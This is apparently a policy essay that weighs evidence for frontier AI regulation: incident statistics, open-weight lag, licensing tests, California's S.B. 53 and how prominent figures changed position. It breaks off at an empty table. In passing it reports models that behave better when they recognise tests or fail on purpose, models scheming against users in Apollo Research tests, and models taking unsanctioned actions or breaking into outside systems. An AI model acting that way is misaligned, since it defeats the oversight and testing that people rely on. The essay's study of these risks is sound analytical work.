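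The strike on the school could have happened without AI, since militaries have hit the wrong building because of outdated information before. In 1999 American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps. If AI contributed to the school strike, it more plausibly did so by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking them all takes 500 hours of work, which is possible with enough staff but easy to skimp on. Even if a human makes every final decision, they may have too little time to notice that a building has become a school.

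The strike is weak evidence in a dispute about frontier models until the Pentagon publishes what it knows. Most of the rules in that dispute would not have applied to it, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. The strike is much more relevant to how armies should use AI. Requiring a minimum amount of human checking for each target might have saved the children even if the software worked as designed.

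### Why rising counts are weak evidence

Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, compiled largely from news reports. Their totals would probably be rising even if AI were not becoming more dangerous, though supporters of regulation often cite the increase.

One reason incident counts rise is that more people use AI. If the number of users triples in a year and the number of incidents doubles, the risk per user falls by a third.

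Incident counts also rise because people look harder. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It later found a fourth in a set of records that the search had missed. That incident happened in January but raised the count in August. Epoch's figures on software flaws have the same weakness, because the number of flaws found jumped just as companies began spending far more on looking for them.

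Reporting habits change too. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) described six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed along with its new disclosure rules. The malware catalogue Malpedia attaches 37 group labels to the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, and one to the espionage report of November 2025. The earlier report covered a single campaign, so the difference in labels doesn't show that criminal activity surged.

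It is also unclear what to count. The UK case consists of 19 unsanctioned actions by two models across 10 runs, and AISI handled it as one security incident. A database could accurately record any of those numbers.

Incident counts would become useful if the search and the definition of an incident stayed fixed. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, including many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Its automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. If the company repeated that scan every year in the same way and published the number of severe cases per million records, a rise or fall in that rate would be evidence that models were getting worse or better. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's judgement of severity, unless an independent group such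 as METR checked a sample.

### What quiet years are worth

Suppose a worried forecaster gives a major AI incident a 25% chance each year, and a relaxed forecaster gives it 5%. The chance of three years without one is then 42% (0.75³) for the worried forecaster and 86% (0.95³) for the relaxed one. Three years without a major incident would therefore favour the relaxed view by about 2 to 1.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance on the worried view | Chance on the relaxed view | Ratio in favour of the relaxed view | Confidence in the worried view, from 50% |
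|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 3 | 42% | 86% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 5 | 24% | 77% | 3.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 6% | 60% | 10.6 | 9% |

A single incident favours the worried view by 5 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from nearly seven quiet years. Quiet periods do support the relaxed view, but only gradually. Skeptics who pointed out that no catastrophe had followed the launch of GPT-5.5 were relying on a couple of months. The chance of two quiet months is 95% if the worried view is right and 99% if the relaxed view is right.

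Many worried people think the danger grows with the models rather than staying constant. If one of them put the risk for the last three years at 2%, 5% and 10%, the fact that those years were quiet hardly counts against them, because that record is about as probable on their view as on the relaxed one. But if the same person puts the risk for the next three years at 25%, 35% and 45%, another three quiet years would count against them by about 3 to 1. Unless they write down such a schedule in advance, they can too easily keep moving the danger into the future.

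A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence if incidents can stay hidden. If only 60% of major incidents ever became public as AI incidents, the ratio after three years without a reported one would fall from 2 to about 1.5. This matters most for open-weight models, because no company has a record of what people do with them. Precautions can also prevent incidents. If Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview prevented an attack, the absence of that attack is evidence that the precaution worked, and the underlying danger may be as large as ever. A supporter of regulation who makes this argument should be able to estimate how many attacks the precaution prevented, because otherwise the same argument could be used to dismiss any number of years without incidents.

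The hardest problem is deciding whether a year was quiet. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a single event was 50 deaths or $100 million of damage. Suppose the strike on Minab is the only event from 2024 to 2026 that might qualify. If AI did not cause it, the three years were quiet, and someone who gave the worried view a 50% chance at the start should now give it 33%. If AI did cause it, and the two forecasters meant to include military targeting, that person should be at about 76%. If they think there is a 30% chance that AI was a cause, they should be at about 46%, almost where they began. The Pentagon's findings could move this person much further than another quiet year would.

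## Would rules work? Evidence on enforcement and timing

Someone who is convinced that AI caused a disaster can still oppose licensing, because a licence might not have prevented it. In the formula for judging a rule, this is a doubt about *r*, the share of the risk that the rule removes. Benchmarks and incident counts are weak evidence about *r*. Better evidence comes from how quickly AI abilities spread despite restrictions, and from the record of rules governments already enforce.

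### How long a restriction can last

A rule that holds back closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer, may achieve little if people can download an equally capable model. For each major downloadable model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its parameters became public. On 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release hasn't shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 this summer.

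The lag is longer in hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged by six to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose parameters came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model finished the hardest network.

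The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

If the government holds back a closed model, the public gets its abilities when the hold ends or when an equally capable open model appears, whichever comes first. The rule can therefore delay access by at most the time open models take to catch up. On the latest figures, even a permanent ban on a closed model would delay public access to its general abilities by about three months and its hacking abilities by six or seven.

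In June, Uren (2026) drew the skeptical conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But a lag of a few months can matter if somebody uses it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Suppose hospitals and other targets need 30 months to fix the weaknesses that a new model exposes. If they start only when the public gets the model, delaying the release by six months only postpones the 30 months of danger. If they get the model six months before everyone else, they are exposed for 24 months, and the rule removes a fifth of the risk (assuming the risk is spread evenly over the 30 months). For the $50 billion licensing law discussed earlier, the threshold for *p* would then be 0.25%, so a skeptic who puts *p* at 0.1% would need evidence with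 a likelihood ratio of 2.5. With a head start of only one month, the threshold would be 1.5% and the ratio about 15.

The lag is therefore a good argument against long bans on closed models, but not against giving defenders early access. Release rules are harder to defend because they must also cover open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. If an American law stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, the same abilities would still be available to anyone who downloaded a stronger Chinese model.

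Chinese developers do sometimes put off a release for safety reasons. In August, Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's parameters to finish its safety work. The delay may have given defenders some time, but users can remove any safeguard from a downloadable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

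### When followers copy the leader

The limit of *L* assumes that open developers would make the same progress without the closed model. This may be wrong, because they may rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times.

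If that's right, holding back a closed model also delays its imitators. Let *k* be the share of the hold that carries over to them. The open model then arrives after *L* + *k* × *d* months, and the public gets the ability then or after *d* months, whichever is sooner. With a six-month lag, the delay is as follows.

| Length of the hold | Delay if nobody copies (*k* = 0) | Delay if half carries over (*k* = 0.5) | Delay if all carries over (*k* = 1) |
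|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |

Copying does not change the effect of a short hold, but it can double or quadruple the effect of a long one. Some skeptics argue that distillation makes American restrictions futile, but it may make them more effective.

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public is a rough natural experiment. Competitors had little chance to copy that model, so if they depended heavily on copying, the gap in hacking ability should have widened. AISI found in December that the gap had stayed roughly the same, which suggests that *k* is well below one. But the evidence is weak, because competitors could still copy OpenAI's GPT-5.5, nearly as good at hacking, and later Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

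Distillation also strengthens the case for a different rule, requiring AI companies to verify their customers and look for large-scale copying. This would lengthen the lag without giving anyone power over releases. It would work imperfectly because, according to the agencies, a grey market of proxies hides who is asking. Honest users would also lose some privacy.

### Tests that a regulator could trust

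A licensing system also needs tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and developers' own results are unreliable for this. Z.ai said its GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. But CAISI, the US government's testing office, found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Developers have a reason to overstate their models' abilities to attract customers, and under a licensing system they would also have a reason to understate them to get a licence.

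Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed its July incident, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 60% of tests and a safe one in 5%. A single clean test is then 2.4 times as likely from the safe model, and should lower an official's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 10%. If the dangerous model recognises three tests in four and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 15% of tests, and the same clean test should lower the estimate only to 18%.

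A bad result would still be informative, raising the official's estimate from 20% to 75% with the first model and to 43% with the test-aware one. Test awareness therefore undermines a licence much more than an if-then commitment, because a licence depends on clean results and an if-then commitment depends on alarming ones. AEI's warning that a safety certificate would give false reassurance is strongest when a licence relies on a test-aware model's clean results. Test awareness distorts tests of ability less than tests of behaviour, because a model can't fake a successful break-in, although it could fail on purpose.

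Legislators also have to decide which models a law covers. California's S.B. 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. These thresholds are easy to check, but they become outdated, as Ball expected. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and fall outside the California law. Distillation would speed this up. As companies spend more on training, ordinary models also exceed the thresholds.

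Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by covering models based on their ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using classified hacking tests, but developers can't predict the result of a secret test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or ability, that officials update as models change. That would remove most of the uncertainty with little harm to security.

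### California's first year

California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let any official block a release.

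The $500 million revenue threshold can miss developers of highly capable models. Z.ai made what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world in June, but its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace would not pass $500 million until 2028.

The public part of the record consists mainly of safety frameworks published by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In February a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because the law required OpenAI to put its promises in writing, but the law is weaker because it let OpenAI choose the wording.

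Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may contain very little. Most categories in the law's definition of a critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems this year without injuring anyone, so the law probably did not require a report. An empty summary would therefore be quite good evidence that legislators defined critical incidents too narrowly, but only weak evidence that frontier models are safe.

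### The federal review system

Reports differ on whether Executive Order 14409 binds companies. Under the White House text, developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, and they can ask whether it is covered and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order does not penalise a company that declines, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this could leave gaps in coverage.

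But the promise not to create a licensing system covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a statute and that courts would quickly stop an attempt, but this protects a company only if it is willing to sue.

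The export controls on Anthropic's models came only ten days after the signing. The Brennan Center (2026) called the directive a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, until the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. Those limits were a minor problem by themselves. The larger problem was that no company could know in advance what would trigger such a hold or end it. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

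The framework that officials completed in August was meant to answer such questions, but they have kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unknown in October which models the framework covers and who has seen it. It is also unclear whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose one of its best independent sources of evidence about them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out.

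### Bad rules or missing ones?

This record supports much of what Ball and Thierer predicted about official discretion. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer called the vetting "not voluntary at all" and worried that companies out of political favour might have to withdraw models on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's directive did come on a Friday, and the company was already fighting the Defense Department in court. The administration may still have had a sound security reason, but outsiders cannot tell because the process is secret, which is itself an argument against the process.

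Supporters of early legislation can cite the same facts. Congress had passed no licensing law, so officials improvised a licensing system from powers written for other purposes. Events like those of June are likely if officials abuse discretion whenever they have it, and about equally likely if governments improvise because they lack clear rules, so the episode does little to settle the disagreement between Ball and Wiblin. But it is strong evidence against the belief that companies stay free to release what they like as long as legislators do nothing.

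That changes the cost side of the calculation. Suppose the $50 billion licensing law would replace an unwritten system that already costs $40 billion in delay and uncertainty. The law would then add only $10 billion in costs. If it still removed an extra tenth of the risk, the threshold would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, which is the skeptic's estimate in the earlier example. If the unwritten system already removed half as much risk as the law would, the threshold would be 0.2%. A skeptic can answer that Ball's worry about lock-in still applies, because the next president could drop the unwritten system in a day, while a statute would stay.

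The law's contents matter a great deal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Someone who fears arbitrary power has reason to prefer that to the present arrangement, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed. California's law raises the fewest of these objections because it gives no official a veto, but for the same reason it could not have stopped a dangerous release.

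### What a year of good data would have to show

| What to measure through 2027 | Result that favours release rules | Result that counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag on private tests after a closed model is held back | The lag grows by about as long as the hold | Equally capable open models arrive on schedule |
| Flaws that trusted partners find with early access | They fix most before an equal open model appears | They fix few, or users install the fixes too late |
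| Serious problems found in government reviews | Several, which the developers then correct | None in 20 reviews |
| Waiting times for models with similar test results | Similar for every company | Longer for companies out of favour |

If a review typically had a one-in-five chance of finding a serious problem, the chance that 20 reviews would find none would be about 1%. If the chance per review were one in 50, it would be about 67%. Twenty clean reviews would therefore be strong evidence that the system finds little, and its supporters should lower their estimate of *r* sharply.

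Supporters could object that companies fix problems before submitting a model because they expect a review. Officials could test this by asking each developer for an early version of the model as well as the final one and counting the serious problems corrected in between. Comparing those counts with counts for models that skipped the review would give a rough estimate of the deterrent effect, though companies that skip it may differ in other ways.

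California needs a different check, because the main risk there is that companies won't report incidents. Researchers could list every serious incident that became public in 2026 and 2027 and ask the state how many of them companies had reported. If companies had reported most of them, along with others that nobody else knew of, the reporting duty would be working. If they had reported almost none, legislators would need to widen the definition of a reportable incident or enforce the duty better.

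Outsiders can use the federal figures only if the administration records and publishes them. It could release waiting times, the number of problems found and the number corrected without revealing any classified tests.

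## Who changed position from 2023 to 2026

Most of these figures will not exist before 2028, but several prominent people and governments have already changed their position on advanced AI or its regulation. In each case it helps to know what they said earlier and when, what they said later, which observation they gave as the reason, and what else could explain the change.

Besides capability evidence, the usual reasons for changing position are a new job, a business interest, a political coalition and public opinion. Statements written at the time are better evidence of someone's reasons than later recollections, because people tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were. Someone can also come to see AI as much more dangerous without changing their view of any law.

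### Researchers and commentators

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and that governments would use AI to terrorise people. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. The reasons he gave were that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Self-interest is a poor explanation, since his warning cast doubt on his own life's work, though at 75 he could leave a job more easily than a younger researcher. He changed his mind about the timing more than about whether AI could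 do harm.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, changed his position at about the same time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That summer he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within years or decades. He named ChatGPT and its successors as the reason. In an August essay he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might be harmful, a difficulty that would have made him slower to change his mind. But he and Hinton are old colleagues who were reacting to the same few models, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence.

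Nathan Robinson, who edits the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, used to think most claims about AI's power were hype, partly because they came from people who had oversold cryptocurrency. In a 2024 article supporting AI safety legislation, quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Robinson wrote that using the tools had changed his mind. He said ChatGPT could play his opponent almost flawlessly when he prepared for a debate. Politics may also have contributed, since the biggest technology companies were fighting California's S.B. 1047, which made AI safety a more attractive cause for a socialist.

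The economist Noah Smith argued in 2023 that language models could not destroy humanity because all they could do was talk to people. In another post, *My thoughts on AI safety*, he explained why he was "not very afraid" of superintelligent AI. By early 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he was losing sleep over the possibility of a terrorist using AI to design viruses and hack automated laboratories into making them. He attributed the change to AI agents that write whole programs by themselves, which he thought he should have foreseen because code is a language and a computer can check whether it works.

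Smith also admitted that an earlier post was gloomier than usual because his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. He attributed his increased worry, however, to the coding agents. The later post is about risk, and he did not say that he had changed his view of any law.

Incidents have changed minds as well. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, changed how its writer felt about AI risk. The writer had read about the subject for years and found the arguments intellectually convincing, but deep down had felt "pretty skeptical" that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. The writer was already active in AI safety and surrounded by people who were worried, so the incident seems to have brought their feelings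 into line with arguments they had already accepted.

### Dean Ball, 2024 to 2026

Ball is the most useful case because he opposed a particular law, supported a later one, and published his thoughts at almost every stage.

In February 2024, in the week that legislators introduced S.B. 1047, Dean Ball attacked the bill in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The first draft asked developers to rule out dangerous abilities before training a model, under penalty of perjury. Ball argued that nobody could do this, because the harm a model can do depends on how well its targets defend themselves. As an example, he posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant, asked GPT-4 in broken English for a message telling staff to reset their passwords, and received a usable phishing email. He also thought the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models. In April,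 in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he called the bill's scenarios of models acting illegally by themselves "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

Legislators amended the bill in the summer. Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the amendments had let him see a plausible case for it, though he remained moderately opposed. He thought its liability rules were premature and disliked that it defined covered models by the computing power used to train them.

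On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In the later interview Ball said this was a main reason he changed his position, because it persuaded him that superhuman coding and mathematics were in sight. But a week after the release, in *An Extraordinary Alien*, he had used o1 to argue against bills like S.B. 1047. OpenAI had made the model more capable by giving it more time to think, apparently without using enough training computation to trigger any proposed law. He concluded that "pre-emptive model-based regulation might not work at all".

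Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 on 29 September. Soon afterwards Ball told Lawfare, a legal publication, that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". He also urged the two sides to split the bill into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and try to agree on each. He then worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than Ball is, on the four requirements they discuss in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

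In December 2024 he connected this support to evidence about models. *Thresholds* discusses tests by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which several models schemed against their users, the full version of o1 most often. He pointed out that the tests were contrived, and trusted the companies to muddle through. But he found the result troubling and wrote that he favoured transparency laws so that outsiders could learn more. This passage is better evidence than the interview that a capability observation influenced him, because he wrote it within days of reading the results.

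By 2025 he supported S.B. 53. He told 80,000 Hours that talks with the people behind S.B. 1047 had also influenced him, as had changes in his thinking unrelated to AI's abilities. He said he had been slightly too optimistic about the method behind o1 and had since "corrected down a little bit."

The bill had changed too. S.B. 53 had no certificate before training, no threat of perjury and no new office to supervise developers, so a person whose view of the danger had not changed could have opposed the first version of S.B. 1047 and supported S.B. 53. Of the features Ball had disliked, only the threshold for computing power survived, and he still dislikes it. To separate the effect of o1 from the effect of the new text, we would need to know what he would have said about a transparency-only law in early 2024, when California had not proposed one. All three of his reasons probably contributed,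 and the change in the bill was probably at least as important as the change in the models.

Later advances changed his views much less. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team that would look six to twelve months ahead. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that models with frightening hacking skills had arrived roughly when he expected. He was surprised by the popularity of coding agents and by progress in simulating the physical world, which cut his forecast for solving a major robotics problem to about eight months. He had also become more cautious about open models, the cause that first brought him into the field. He called himself a "spiritual supporter" of them but described the economics and the national security realities as "pretty rough".

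He said he was joining because he could not think clearly about AI companies as new centres of power without seeing one from the inside. He kept the right to publish his own views. He supported S.B. 53 before he took the job, so the job can't explain that support, but it is relevant to judging what he writes about regulation from now on.

### Company leaders

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (full answer in Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). When Senator Ted Cruz asked him on 8 May 2025 what would happen if America adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

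Altman cited no finding about what AI could do. He argued that American companies need computing power, algorithms and data to make the best products, and that if rules hold them back, people will use someone else's (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He thought America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". This is a reason to worry about rules on training data or construction, but it applies less directly to a licence to release a finished model. He did not reject all rules, and agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense.

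The Senate audience had changed by 2025. The 2023 hearing opened with an AI imitation of Senator Richard Blumenthal's voice warning about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by warning against European-style rules. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that another party was now in power, and *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post by thezvi, included a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

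The election can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 in the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, saying that frontier rules should be federal. Business interest fits the whole record better. In 2023 OpenAI was far ahead, and a licence would have burdened its smaller rivals. By 2025 it had strong competitors at home and in China. Microsoft moved in the same direction: its president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing for the most capable models in May 2023, then sat beside Altman in 2025 and warned against pre-approval requirements.

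Altman kept the same position after Mythos. In June 2026, he asked Congress to fund more federal testing and reject mandatory approval (The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved toward stricter regulation. In 2025 his company campaigned for transparency laws. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, including government power to block a model's release. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, which in his view had put beyond doubt that AI models were now strategically important to nations.

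He gave two accounts of his earlier position in the same essay, and both may be partly true. In the first, transparency was the right policy for 2023 to 2025 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and an early law might have missed them. In the second, he and others who worried about safety had known that such measures were "not enough" but felt that nothing more was possible. Mythos changed his view of what the law should be if the first account is right, or of what Congress might pass if the second is.

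Anthropic's interests also matter. The evidence came from its own product, and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one. But his proposed rules would also apply to Anthropic, and he asked for protection against political favouritism. Later that month the government restricted Anthropic's models by other means.

### Governments

Britain's position on binding AI rules changed less than its apparent turn away from safety suggests. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". A week later he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk, and launched the AI Safety Institute. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025, with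 no such bill before Parliament, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected a clearer focus on crime and national security, and cited no new finding about AI. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and on the day of the renaming it announced a partnership with Anthropic. The government wanted investment and good relations with the new administration in Washington, which probably explains the missing bill better than any evidence about models. The institute kept testing for dangerous abilities and later produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos.

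Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed S.B. 53 exactly a year later. In his veto letter, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But S.B. 53 also covers only models above a computing-power threshold, and it places its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. If this objection had been his main reason for the veto, he should have vetoed S.B. 53 as well.

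*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) emphasises public trust and innovation, but new evidence had appeared since his veto. LawAI pointed out that o1 did substantially better on questions about practical laboratory work, and that studies in December 2024 had found models more willing to undermine their users' goals. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto also concluded that evidence of such risks had grown, so capability evidence may have reached him through his advisers.

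A simpler explanation is that Newsom received a different bill. Analysts for the California Legislature described S.B. 53 as "much narrower" than S.B. 1047 and as an attempt to carry out the expert group's recommendations. Alexander suspects donor influence, noting that the investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against S.B. 1047. Alexander's account is partisan, since he supported the bill, and it relies on anonymous sources, but the donation is not in doubt. Public opinion doesn't explain the change, because Californians already favoured S.B. 1047 by 62% to 25% before the veto, in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

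The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year version in May. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed a shorter version with him and then abandoned it, citing the need to protect children and musicians from AI. Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers, and neither their objection nor Blackburn's was about frontier models.

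One House member, Marjorie Taylor Greene, gave a reason related to AI's abilities. She admitted in June that she had voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. She concluded that Congress should not stop states from making AI rules, while Ball starts from the same uncertainty and concludes that governments should avoid ambitious ones.

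The Trump administration changed direction more than once. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", three days later. By May 2026 his officials were discussing reviews of AI models before release, a change Platformer attributed to the model Mythos. Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had named the model himself. Mythos had also rattled Vice President JD Vance, according to Pethokoukis (2026) in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*.

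Trump shelved one draft order in May and signed the voluntary one on 2 June. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) called the signed order a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach. Export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days after the signing. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after the company agreed to work with the government on future releases.

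Mythos was clearly a cause of this turn, but attention mattered as much as evidence. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Rinehart recalls telling someone from the national security world about nearly a decade of work on AI policy. The person laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Ball, who had been watching closely, found the same model unsurprising.

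A political quarrel may partly explain the export controls. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were in court. Ball said the controls came with about 90 minutes' notice and that officials kept changing their explanation before settling on Anthropic's decision to give a South Korean telecoms company access. He also thought the government had real security concerns.

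Trump's statements moved back and forth in the autumn. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He cited no new finding for any of these changes. The statements are less contradictory than they look, since a person can dismiss the risk of extinction, worry about hacking and still dislike strict laws.

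### People who did not move

Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licensing in a June 2023 essay, arguing that it was neither feasible nor effective because the cost of building a capable model would keep falling. They made much the same argument in 2025 and defended it against Thompson in 2026. Their thesis allows for rapid progress in AI methods, so three years of record benchmark scores did not require them to revise it. The lag of a few months between closed and open models is also about what they expected.

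Yann LeCun is another example. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He worked for Meta at the time, so he had an interest in saying so, but he also argued that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a model of the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, drew the opposite conclusion from the same models.

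James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, granted in May 2026 that Mythos had changed the political debate but argued that "it didn't change the right answer". He thought it didn't matter for policy whether Anthropic had overstated the model's skill. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was still accusing Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). Cruz had used the same comparison against S.B. 1047 at the hearing in May 2025. Pethokoukis and Castro object to government permission itself, so evidence of danger alone has little effect on their position.

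### How many changes rest on capability evidence

| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Capability observation named | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
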